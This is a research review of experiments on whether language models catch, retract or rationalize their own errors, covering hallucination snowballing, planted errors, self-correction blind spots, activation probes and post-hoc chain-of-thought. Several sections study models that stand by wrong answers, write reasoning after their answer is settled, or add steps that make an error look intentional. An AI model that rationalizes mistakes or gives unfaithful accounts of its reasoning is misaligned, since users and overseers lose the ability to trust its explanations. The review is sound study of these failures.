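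Subtracting v also changed how the models continued. Llama then almost never stopped after the name and tended to add details, such as a birthplace, that the answer could be checked against. The researchers next copied separate parts of the altered computation into an unaltered model. Copying the information that later tokens received from the answer had a large effect, but copying how strongly those tokens attended to the answer had little.

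The same mechanism remained after further training. Yang and Jia trained Llama to follow each name with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". Recall rose from 26% to 85% on the birthplace questions and from 15% to 90% on the celebrity questions, with precision at 78% and 90%. The original probe also tracked correctness more closely, which suggests the model had learned to assess its answers better and not merely to use a new phrase. However, the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions.

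These findings challenge the idea that a model knows its answer is wrong and argues for it anyway. Most of the time, the models stood by answers that they internally represented as true. This would be rationalization only if writing the answer made the model treat it as true. Yang and Jia probed the model only after it had answered, so their results cannot show which came first. The results on the celebrity questions also have a simpler explanation. Models recall a celebrity's parents more easily than they recall the celebrity from the parents, so a model may fail to find the right name and accept a plausible one without being committed to it. The experiments also counted retractions, not false reasons, so they don't show whether a model that keeps its answer will invent evidence for it.

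The word "belief" is also open to doubt. Yang and Jia trained a different probe on the model's own right and wrong answers, and it told them apart with 82% accuracy. The network therefore contained some information about the error, but not in the form that leads to a retraction. When they used this probe to decide which answers to push towards "false" and which towards "true", Llama's recall on the birthplace questions rose to 74%, at a precision of 81%, without retraining. So the model may hold a signal of the error that its ordinary generation does not use, rather than being ignorant of the error or knowingly defending it.

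A small test on school mathematics problems gave a similar result. The researchers collected 188 incorrect solutions from Llama and shifted its activations around the first mistaken token. Llama then reached the right answer in 38% of cases when they pushed the activations towards "false", and in 18% when they pushed them towards "true". Any disturbance seems to correct some solutions, so the push towards "false" accounts for about 20 of the 38 percentage points.

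### When one false claim follows another

Snowballing has little room to develop in a short answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied longer texts, such as biographies. A version of Claude with web search split each text into claims and looked for evidence for each. Chakrabarti treats unsupported claims as fabricated.

The comparison of neighboring claims used four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Chakrabarti calculated the relative risk, which is the rate of false claims immediately after a false claim divided by the rate immediately after a true one. The figures below come only from answers that contained both true and false claims, to avoid comparing easy topics with very hard ones. The last column was calculated for this report from the rounded percentages.

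| Qwen3 size | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.4 |

The relative risk rises with every increase in model size, partly because it has a low ceiling for the smallest model. That model makes a false claim 74% of the time even after a true one, so its relative risk cannot exceed 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a false claim after a false one by the odds after a true one, has no such ceiling. It jumps between the two smallest models and then barely changes. The chance that a false claim is followed by another falls from 80% to 50% as size increases, so larger models are more likely to make a true claim after an error.

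False claims could also cluster without influencing each other. If a model has learned about a singer's albums but not her childhood, it will probably get several claims about her childhood wrong in a row. Leaving out the all-true and all-false answers controls for the difficulty of the topic as a whole, but not for differences in difficulty within it. Chakrabarti also did not ask the models about their false claims separately, so the figures include errors from gaps in knowledge as well as snowballing in Zhang's sense.

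To look for a cause, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing. A larger model from the same family, which the paper calls the oracle, ran alongside and calculated its own probability for every candidate token x. The gap between the two models is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the smaller model's probability and p_O the oracle's. If the smaller model gives "1893" a probability of 20% and the oracle gives it 0.2%, δ is log 100, or about 4.6. The average of δ over the smaller model's candidates, μ, measures how far the two models disagree overall. The variance of δ measures how unevenly that disagreement is spread, and Chakrabarti calls it decoding risk. When the oracle strongly favored a token that the smaller model underrated, the intervention replaced the smaller model's probabilities for a couple of tokens with

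q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The squared term makes tokens with an unusual gap less likely, and a larger λ strengthens this effect. The number ν keeps the average gap at μ. The intervention therefore discourages extreme disagreements with the oracle without bringing the smaller model closer to it on average.

In six models from three families, this cut the rate of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3-14B, the rate fell from 22% to 9%. Chakrabarti also tried increasing the variance, which gave no benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so random disturbance alone does not explain the improvement in those models. The Llama models had no usable comparison of this kind.

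The size of the effect is less certain. Chakrabarti picked the best of a dozen settings for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo tests used only 20 to 23 answers each. The paper describes the reductions as a ceiling because the method requires a stronger model. Keeping the average gap fixed prevents a general shift towards the oracle, but the oracle's knowledge still determines which tokens the formula suppresses. In the example above, "1893" would be an obvious target. Some of the false claims may therefore have disappeared because the better-informed oracle flagged them, and not because the intervention broke a chain of errors.

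Another version applied the change only between one false claim and the next. It prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, even though the first one stayed in the text. But Chakrabarti had selected passages in which the second claim was false, so resampling the tokens would have made some of those claims true even without the change. With Qwen3-8B, half of the claims that follow a false one are true. This version included no harmless change for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction the intervention caused.

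Chakrabarti attributes the clustering to left-to-right models conditioning on their own output. Every model in the study generates text this way, so the study does not compare them with a model that can erase what it has written. The results do show that the next claim can be true even when the prefix contains a false one.

### Do larger models snowball faster?

The claim in the subtitle of Chakrabarti's paper, "Hallucinations Snowball Faster in Bigger Language Models", rests partly on the relative risks above and partly on how the share of false claims changes between the start and the end of an answer. The table gives the Qwen3 results for biographies from the FActScore benchmark. The share at the end follows from the other two figures. For the 32B model, it is 13.8% × (1 + 2.296), or about 45%.

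| Qwen3 size | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% | 0.72 |
| 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 0.82 |
| 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% | 1.78 |
| 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 1.12 |
| 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% | 1.09 |
| 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% | 1.65 |

The largest model gets worse by 229.6% and the smallest by 1.6%, which is the contrast the title refers to. But the smallest model starts at 97% false, so it has almost no room to get worse. The largest model is more accurate throughout. Even at the end of a biography, it is wrong less than half as often as the smallest is at the beginning.

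The largest model loses more accuracy in absolute terms, about 32 percentage points compared with fewer than two. But on the log-odds scale, which accounts for the models' different starting accuracies, the decline does not grow steadily with size. It is steepest for the 4B model, and in the OLMo family it is smaller for the 32B model than for the 7B model. The 32B Qwen3 model ends with a higher estimated share of false claims than the 14B model, but the relative increases for both models are very uncertain.

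Accuracy can also decline over the course of a biography without snowballing, because biographies usually open with what a person is famous for and move on to details that fewer sources mention. A model that is reliable on the famous facts but not on the rest would become less accurate towards the end even if none of its errors affected the others. A larger model, which gets more of the famous facts right, would show a larger drop.

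## Experiments that plant errors or change their apparent author

When a model makes a mistake by itself, it is hard to know whether it could have recognized the mistake. Researchers can reduce this doubt by inserting an error of their own into text that the model then continues. They can also change who appears to have written the same error. Apparent authorship makes a large difference in these experiments, but a smaller one for errors that models make naturally. Experiments on flawed reasoning have produced conflicting results about how well models recover.

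### The same error in the user's message and in the model's

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench contains three sets of errors. The simplest has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The second has solutions to 1,313 school mathematics problems, and GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each solution. The third has a language model's solutions to 448 harder problems, each containing a genuine error rather than an inserted one. Each error appears either in the user's message or in the model's own.

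Tsui then calculates a model's blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. If a model's accuracy is 80% after the user's error and 20% after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2 / 0.8, or 75%. Dividing by the accuracy after the user's error is meant to adjust for problems the model cannot solve, since it will fail those in both conditions.

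The average blind spot of 14 models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy, including a third condition in which Tsui added "Wait" after the model's own error.

| Error set | Model's own error | Model's own error, then "Wait" | User's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School mathematics | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 50% | 62% |

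More capable models also had a blind spot. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was the user's, but only 43% when the error was its own.

These scores measure right answers, so a model gets credit if it contradicts its error without retracting it, but not if it stops after the error. In Tsui's printed example, the model ends its message right after saying that 1 + 1 is 3. It neither corrects nor defends the mistake, much like the models in Yang and Jia's experiments that stopped after a wrong name.

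The model's task also differs between the two conditions. When the error is in the user's message, the model writes a new message and can solve the problem by ignoring the user's solution and starting again. When the error is in the model's own message, that message often already contains a final answer at the point where the model takes over. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from a tendency to end a message once it contains an answer.

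### Why "Wait" helps

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The wrong answer was still in the prefix and the model still wrote from left to right, so neither had been preventing the correction. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost matching R1, the version trained to reason.

"Wait" keeps the message from ending, and it is also a word that people often write before they reconsider. The word "is" in Yang and Jia's experiment only kept the message from ending, and it helped on just one of their two sets of questions. Tsui's benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it cannot measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one. That matters because someone who doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to add the word to all of them.

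Tsui argues that training data explains why the models often fail to correct themselves. In five datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the median example contains no correction markers, such as "Wait", "But" or "Hold on". In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Longer texts have more room for such words, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference.

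Tsui found stronger evidence by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, which reduced the model's blind spot by 76.0%. Its accuracy after its own errors rose from 14% to 62% on the trivial questions, from 2% to 36% on school mathematics and from 2% to 23% on the harder problems. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model must have learned a general habit rather than the facts it needed for these problems.

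This result supports training data as a cause, because the model improved without any change to how it generates text. The examples may also have taught it to write longer working. Tsui attributes much of the improvement to the corrections in the examples, but notes that even the plain solutions contain some trial and error, such as ruling out wrong multiple-choice options. The ratio also makes the improvement look slightly larger on two of the sets, where accuracy after the user's errors fell by 10 to 12 percentage points.

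### Changing the role inside the network

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two conditions in the models' activations. At the last token of each error, Tsui subtracted the activation in the user condition from the activation in the model condition, and averaged the result over many errors:

d = average of (h_model − h_user)

Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processes its own error should push the network towards the state it would be in if the user had made the error. On school mathematics, Tsui raised Llama's accuracy from 2% to 26% by subtracting three times d, and to 31% by subtracting five times d. Shifts of the same size in a random direction left accuracy at 2% to 3%. Moving the error to the user's message raised it to 65%.

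The direction d came from the school mathematics problems, but it also improved corrections on the harder problems in both models and on the trivial questions in one of them. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along d, so it must encourage corrections through a largely separate mechanism.

The meaning of d is less clear because the error's role and position change together. The direction could represent "the user wrote this" or "a message has ended and a reply is due". With the strongest shift, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant message before correcting the error, which fits both readings. Tsui therefore draws a conclusion only about conversational role, not about authorship.

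### Models rarely catch their natural errors in a user's message

Tsui also tested errors that three small models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When Tsui put one of these errors in a user's message to the model that had made it, the model reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

When the error was planted in the user's message, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer on 80% of the trivial questions, 65% of the school mathematics problems and 18% of the harder ones. It reached the right answer after only 4% to 11% of its own natural errors, depending on the collection.

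The most obvious explanation is that the model doesn't know the right answer. Its natural errors come mostly on questions it finds difficult, whereas many of the planted errors are on questions it would otherwise answer correctly. In one collection, leaving out two sources of especially hard mathematics problems raised the share from 6–10% to 10–13%, though these estimates are based on 64 to 105 errors per model.

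But a model may fail to correct an error in the user's message even when it has the knowledge to catch it, because it defers to the user or because the wrong solution leads it to repeat the same reasoning. Tsui therefore treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of the correct answers may also be luck, since a model that retries a hard problem will sometimes solve it without noticing the original mistake. To measure this, researchers would have to give the model the same questions again without the wrong solution.

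The 64.5% blind spot does not estimate how many natural errors a model could correct. Tsui chose natural errors that the models had left uncorrected, so the models' accuracy on them in the original condition is zero, and the formula would give 100% if a model caught even one of them in a user's message. Moving a natural error to the user's message led these small models to the right answer at most about one time in ten.

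A network may still contain some information about the errors it fails to correct. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning was correct. The probe would rank a correct piece of reasoning above an incorrect one about 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that used only surface features of the text. The models nevertheless rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when their reasoning was wrong and 4.87 when it was correct.

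The probe already reached 79% at the first step of the reasoning, when many of the errors had probably not happened yet. It may therefore be partly detecting that a question is hard, rather than where the mistake is. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to correct the reasoning, including shifting the activations and asking the model to correct itself, but none worked. A network can apparently contain a sign that its answer is likely to be wrong without containing the right answer.

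### An answer attributed to another model

Another experiment keeps the answer in the same position and changes only who is said to have given it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models, mainly Google's small Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave the model advice from a fictional language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final choice. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. The prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx".

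The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85% with the first answer hidden and 39% with it visible. When the adviser gave no answer, the model never abandoned a visible first answer.

The researchers then told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The change rate was 31.3% with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible, which is not a significant difference. Seeing the answer made the model more likely to keep it only when the prompt presented it as the model's own.

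Left-to-right generation alone cannot easily explain this. In both versions, the first answer was in the prefix and the model could not erase it. If any answer in the prefix made the model more likely to repeat it, an answer attributed to another model should have had the same effect. The model also made its final choice in a new message each time, so the result cannot depend on being partway through a message, as Tsui's might. Left-to-right generation does allow the difference, because the model conditions on the words that name the author. But the model must have learned in training to treat "your answer" differently from "another model's answer".

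Kumaran and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the model copied its initial answer without rereading the question. To check this, they asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own right answer only 8.8% of the time. The second was that models give more weight to anything in the prompt than to facts they have to recall, so they invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17% of the time) than when it was hidden (33%).

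Seeing its earlier answer gave the model little new evidence for keeping it, because the same network had produced that answer from the same question. When the model received no advice, its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly if the earlier answer was hidden, but was 21 percentage points too high if the answer was visible.

The model was not stubborn in general. By Bayes' rule, a model that is 80% sure of its answer and hears disagreement from an adviser with 70% accuracy should lower its confidence to

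(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

Gemma should therefore keep its answer. But when its first answer was hidden, it lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would. With a 70% accurate adviser, it switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was at least 96%. Even when the prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, the threshold was 77%.

GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. But the models gave only a final choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would make up evidence for an answer.

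### Errors from earlier turns

Earlier mistakes can also affect a model's later work without the model defending them. Sinha and colleagues studied this with the running-total task described earlier, giving the models one number to look up and add in each turn. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

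The model's later mistakes might come from the growing length of the conversation or from its earlier mistakes. To separate these possible causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in the same format, controlled the share of errors in it, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

The model became less accurate as the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They count an update as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop in accuracy is not merely the result of carrying an old mistake forward.

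Larger models handled long conversations better but did not overcome self-conditioning. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will match what came before, so a history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. This would be the same mechanism that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. It doesn't require the model to favor its own answers, and the experiment did not test whether the same errors would do less harm if they were attributed to someone else.

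A planted error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then replaced one of the model's numbers with a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still 10 too high. When each new message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

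The task told the model to carry its count forward, so it was following instructions more than defending a mistake. A single reminder was less reliable in another test, in which Serval inserted irrelevant text before every message. The added text caused the model to make counting errors by itself in 15 of 20 runs. One reminder after the first error had no lasting effect in at least six of these runs, and in four others the model recovered for a while and then miscounted again.

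The Qwen3 models that write hidden reasoning before each answer did not show self-conditioning in Sinha's experiment. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers give two possible reasons. Training with rewards for right answers may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn.

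The second explanation fits the models' reasoning, in which they avoided the earlier errors by not referring back to their previous answers. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped models that do not reason before answering. But telling models to check their previous total had mixed results, and written reasoning that stayed in the conversation did not prevent self-conditioning in the Gemma models.

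### When reasoning starts badly

Reasoning models do worse when the flaw is in the reasoning they are writing. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested this on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students. For each model, the researchers picked ten questions that it answered correctly only some of the time, and took one wrong attempt at each. They kept the first 15% of each attempt and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was almost 20 percentage points lower than when the model started from scratch. The paper calls this the "prefix dominance trap".

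Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in *Well Begun, Half Done*, using AIME and a set of difficult science questions. Continuing from the first 15% of a wrong attempt lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 percentage points, while continuing from the same share of a correct attempt raised it by up to 20.2 points. Adding "wait" or "however" after the bad openings helped little, recovering at most 9.2%.

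Both studies present their results as evidence that models cannot escape a bad start, but the way they chose the openings produces much of this effect. Suppose a is the chance of reaching the right answer from a particular opening, and A is the average of a over all the openings that a model writes for a question. Openings with a low a appear more often among wrong attempts, in proportion to 1 − a. The average accuracy when continuing from the openings of wrong attempts is therefore

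A − Var(a) / (1 − A)

where Var(a) is the variance of a. Continuing from the openings of correct attempts gives A + Var(a) / A. The gap is thus a measure of how much openings differ in quality.

For example, suppose half of a model's openings lead to the right answer 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The average, A, is 65% and the variance is 0.0625. Accuracy from the openings of wrong attempts is then 65% minus 0.0625 / 0.35, or about 47%. That is 18 percentage points below the average, even though the model recovers from its weaker openings 40% of the time.

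Some of the bad openings may also contain no mistake, only an unpromising method, because the researchers selected openings by the final answer. A student who chose that method in an exam would do worse too, even if they could erase their work. The drop shows that the first part of the reasoning matters, but it doesn't show that the model rationalizes mistakes in it.

Models can also partly recover from a bad opening. In *Learning from Peers*, parallel attempts at the same question exchanged short summaries. For one model, this reduced the drop from 19.9 to 7.8 percentage points, with the bad opening still in the prefix. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models to continue from the openings of wrong attempts and reports that they get better at recovering from early mistakes.

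### Why the results on recovery differ

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted complete wrong solutions from a very small model into the reasoning of larger models and had them continue. Accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but the models still did far worse than when they solved the problems from scratch. They were also worse at judging whether a wrong solution was correct than at solving the problem themselves, so some of these failures may come from not recognizing the error.

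The researchers also inserted reasoning about a completely different question, such as one about photosynthesis in the middle of an algebra problem. Most models could tell that the text was irrelevant when asked, but they often continued with the wrong topic when the same text appeared in their own reasoning. With short insertions, the larger models did this more than the smaller ones. A model can evidently recognize a problem when asked about it and still fail to act on it while writing.

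von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They took correct reasoning from nine models, cut it off at one of five points and inserted a disruption, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. The model then continued eight times from there. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem. Early disruptions did more damage than late ones, and larger models generally recovered better.

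These experiments differ in where the error was, what kind of error it was and how hard the task was:

| Experiment | Where the flaw was | Type of flaw | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Earlier turns | Wrong totals | Easy steps, all facts in the prompt | No effect on reasoning models |
| von Recum and colleagues | Current reasoning | One false step after correct ones | All nine models could solve them | Mostly recovered |
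| Yang and colleagues | Current reasoning | A complete wrong solution | Mixed difficulty | Large drop |
| Sun and colleagues | Current reasoning | Opening of the model's own wrong attempt | Difficult | Drop of up to 27.5 points |

Sinha's result differs from the bad openings mainly in where the errors are. Sinha's errors are in earlier turns, so a reasoning model can ignore them and recalculate the answer, whereas a model given a bad opening has to detect the flaw in its current reasoning and backtrack. Sinha's results therefore show that recalculating protects a model from earlier errors, but not that reasoning models are good at correcting themselves.

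Differences in the tasks and types of error explain much of the remaining difference in results. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, and they usually left the correct reasoning before the false step in place, so the model could return to that reasoning. Sun and colleagues used openings that had already led the same model to a wrong answer, so whatever caused that failure might cause another.

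The same differences may explain why "Wait" helped a lot in Tsui's experiments but little after bad openings. Tsui added it to models that rarely recheck their own text, whereas reasoning models already do so. One of these, QwQ-32B, began with "Wait" about three-quarters of the time after one of its own errors in the two mathematics sets. Adding the word again changes little, and it doesn't give the model a better method for a problem that is hard for it.

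### What planted errors can show about natural ones

Planting errors lets researchers test cause and effect. If a model corrects an error in the user's message but leaves the same error in its own, ignorance cannot fully explain why it left the error. Varying the number of planted errors in a history also shows that earlier errors cause later ones. This is difficult to establish from naturally occurring errors, because hard questions produce them in clusters.

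The size of these effects depends on which errors the researchers choose, so it does not measure how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. Planted errors may be easier to correct than natural ones, because the model would have been unlikely to write them. When a model makes its own error, whatever caused the error is still present as it continues. In the bridge example, a model that believes the bridge opened in 1893 already has a reason to support its "No", while a model that knows the right date can easily reject an inserted "No".

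Inserted text can also make a model less accurate for reasons unrelated to the error. von Recum and colleagues had another model rewrite correct reasoning without changing its meaning. The reasoning models became less accurate when they continued from the rewritten version, apparently because it contained fewer expressions of doubt and the models kept writing in the same confident style. A model may therefore fail to correct a planted error partly because the error is written confidently. An experiment can control for this by comparing the error with a correct step inserted in the same style.

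*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models often give the right final answer after an inserted error has corrupted their written reasoning. An experiment that scores only final answers would count these cases as recoveries, although the mistake is still in the reasoning.

Of these experiments, the one by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest to testing for rationalization, because they used the model's own answers and changed only the stated author. A follow-up could ask the model to explain its final choice, then check each claim in a new conversation. This would show whether the model also invents better reasons for an answer when it believes the answer is its own.

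## When the answer is settled during written reasoning

A model may lean towards an answer before it writes anything. If it then writes reasons for that answer, an early mistake in the text cannot have caused the answer. Researchers therefore need to know when the model settled on its answer before they blame left-to-right generation for a false justification.

Researchers have three ways to find out when a model settles on its answer. They can stop the reasoning partway and force an answer, alter a step and see whether the final answer changes, or read and change the model's activations. These methods measure different things, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between their results.

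### Forcing an answer partway through

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut off models' reasoning after each sentence to see what answer they would give at that point. Once the answer stops changing, the paper calls the rest of the reasoning post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after the conclusion was inevitable. It adds that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

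*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to five reasoning models: four from the Qwen3 family and GPT-OSS-20B. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and the beginning of an answer, then recorded the model's completion. The first four rows of the table give the range across these models. The last three rows are for harder tests: expert questions from many fields, graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

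| Task | Answer never changed | Reasoning written after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39% | 50% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36% | 46% |
| AIME 2026 | 27% | 16% |

The last column evidently covers only cases where the answer changed at least once, since the paper's formula would give 100% for the others.

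Datta and colleagues emphasize that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. But the 32% combines tool selection, where the answer almost never changes, with mathematics, where it changes more than three-quarters of the time. The effect of stopping Qwen3-4B before it had reasoned at all also varied widely by task. It lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on multiple choice and 60 on mathematics.

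Datta and colleagues trained a probe to detect when a model's answer would no longer change. Stopping the reasoning at that point saved about 500 tokens per query, and performance fell by less than two percentage points. Much of the later text therefore appears to be unnecessary, although the model may still be checking its answer after the answer stops changing.

An early answer can also be a guess that the model never improves on. The model tested on Humanity's Last Exam got 5.2% of the questions right, so at least 86% of the answers that never changed were wrong. The method doesn't show whether the model supported these wrong answers with claims it would reject elsewhere or lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

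Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, seems to find that answers are settled late in the reasoning. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 200 school mathematics problems and asked for the final answer after each step. Accuracy was 1.5% before any reasoning, 2% after the first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% when the model finished. The early commitment ratio, which is the number of correct answers after the first step divided by the number at the end, was 3.5% for this model and 4.1% for the 7B version.

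These results are compatible with Datta's. Suppose a model writes ten steps of equal length and finds the answer in the sixth. Garcia's ratio would show no early commitment, because the answer was not available after the first step. Datta's measure would count the last four steps, or 40% of the reasoning, as coming after the decision. The models also differ in that Garcia's write short solutions, while Datta's often write thousands of tokens and may recheck an answer several times.

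When a question requires several steps of calculation, the model usually reaches the answer while writing, and a reasoning model may keep writing for some time afterwards. "Decide early" fairly describes only questions that the model can answer almost immediately. The low ratio includes only correct answers, so it would not change if a model settled on a wrong answer in its first step and kept supporting it to the end. The ratio therefore cannot rule out answers settled before any reasoning begins, as Garcia concludes it does.

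### What corruption tests pick up

In a corruption test, researchers replace correct steps with wrong ones and conclude that the model relied on those steps if its final answer changes. Garcia shows that many of these tests measure something simpler than this reliance, because the standard example solutions end with a sentence that states the answer, such as "The answer is 24".

When Garcia put errors into the last third of each solution, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. Errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. When Garcia removed the sentence that stated the answer and repeated the test, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, so the larger drop doesn't show that the important computation happens in the last steps.

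Garcia then left the reasoning correct and changed only the stated answer. Qwen 2.5-3B repeated the wrong answer in 63% of cases, Mistral-7B in 98% and Qwen 2.5-7B in 100%. Larger models did so less often, with Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) at 30% and Qwen 2.5-32B at 1%. Whether Qwen 2.5-3B had written the reasoning itself made no clear difference. A version of Qwen 2.5-7B without chat training also repeated the wrong answer 90% of the time, so chat training cannot be the main cause.

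A wrong answer had much less influence when it came before the correct reasoning than when it came at the end. In a milder version of the test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer at the end of the reasoning 59% of the time, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a line before the question. This suggests that a model might recover after opening with a mistaken "No". But Garcia supplied the correct reasoning, and a model that has to write its own could fit it to the "No".

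Corruption tests can also underestimate how much a model relies on its written steps. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step and altered one digit in its working, for example changing "511 + 30" to "611 + 30". The model would continue with 641 if it relied on the written numbers, or 541 if it already had the result. On average across the steps, it followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original.

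Kang and colleagues suspected that the alteration itself had changed how the network processed the problem, so this result might not mean that much of the working had no effect on the answer. They recorded the network's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, on unaltered additions. They then forced the network to use these patterns while it read altered working. On the step they examined most closely, the share of altered results rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from other altered additions, the share was only 14.7%, so forcing a pattern on the network does not by itself explain the increase.

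The model apparently relies on its written steps in ordinary use but ignores a number that doesn't fit. A model that ignores a planted error may therefore have used the same step when it was correct. This limits what we can learn about normal reasoning from any corruption test.

Kang and colleagues also let the model continue after an alteration. They labeled all 3,072 results with an automatic grader and 60 of them by hand.

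| What the model did | By hand | Automatic grader |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged and corrected the error | 73% | 67% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong sum | 3% | 12% |
| Gave the right sum without acknowledging the error | 13% | 6% |
| Added a step that made the error part of a valid calculation | 10% | 16% |

In one case of the last kind, the working for 252 + 175 contained an incorrect 500, and the model subtracted 325 to make up for it. This resembles rationalization because it makes a mistake look intentional. However, the subtraction preserved the right answer, which the model could evidently calculate without the altered step.

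### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Examining a model's activations is a more direct way to test whether its answer comes before the text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five chat models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible, or whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

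The researchers read the activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step", before the model had written a word. From 500 examples per task, they calculated the direction

w = μ_yes − μ_no

where μ_yes is the average activation on questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", and μ_no is the average for "no". The method resembles the belief probe of Yang and Jia, except that they read the activations after the answer. Cox and colleagues then measured how often w would rank a new "yes" case above a new "no" case, with 50% being chance.

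They also tested how easily the models' answers changed. They took 50 correct responses per model and task and replaced the reasoning with either three dots or a subtly altered version that implied the opposite answer.

| Task | Ranking accuracy before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 99–100% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
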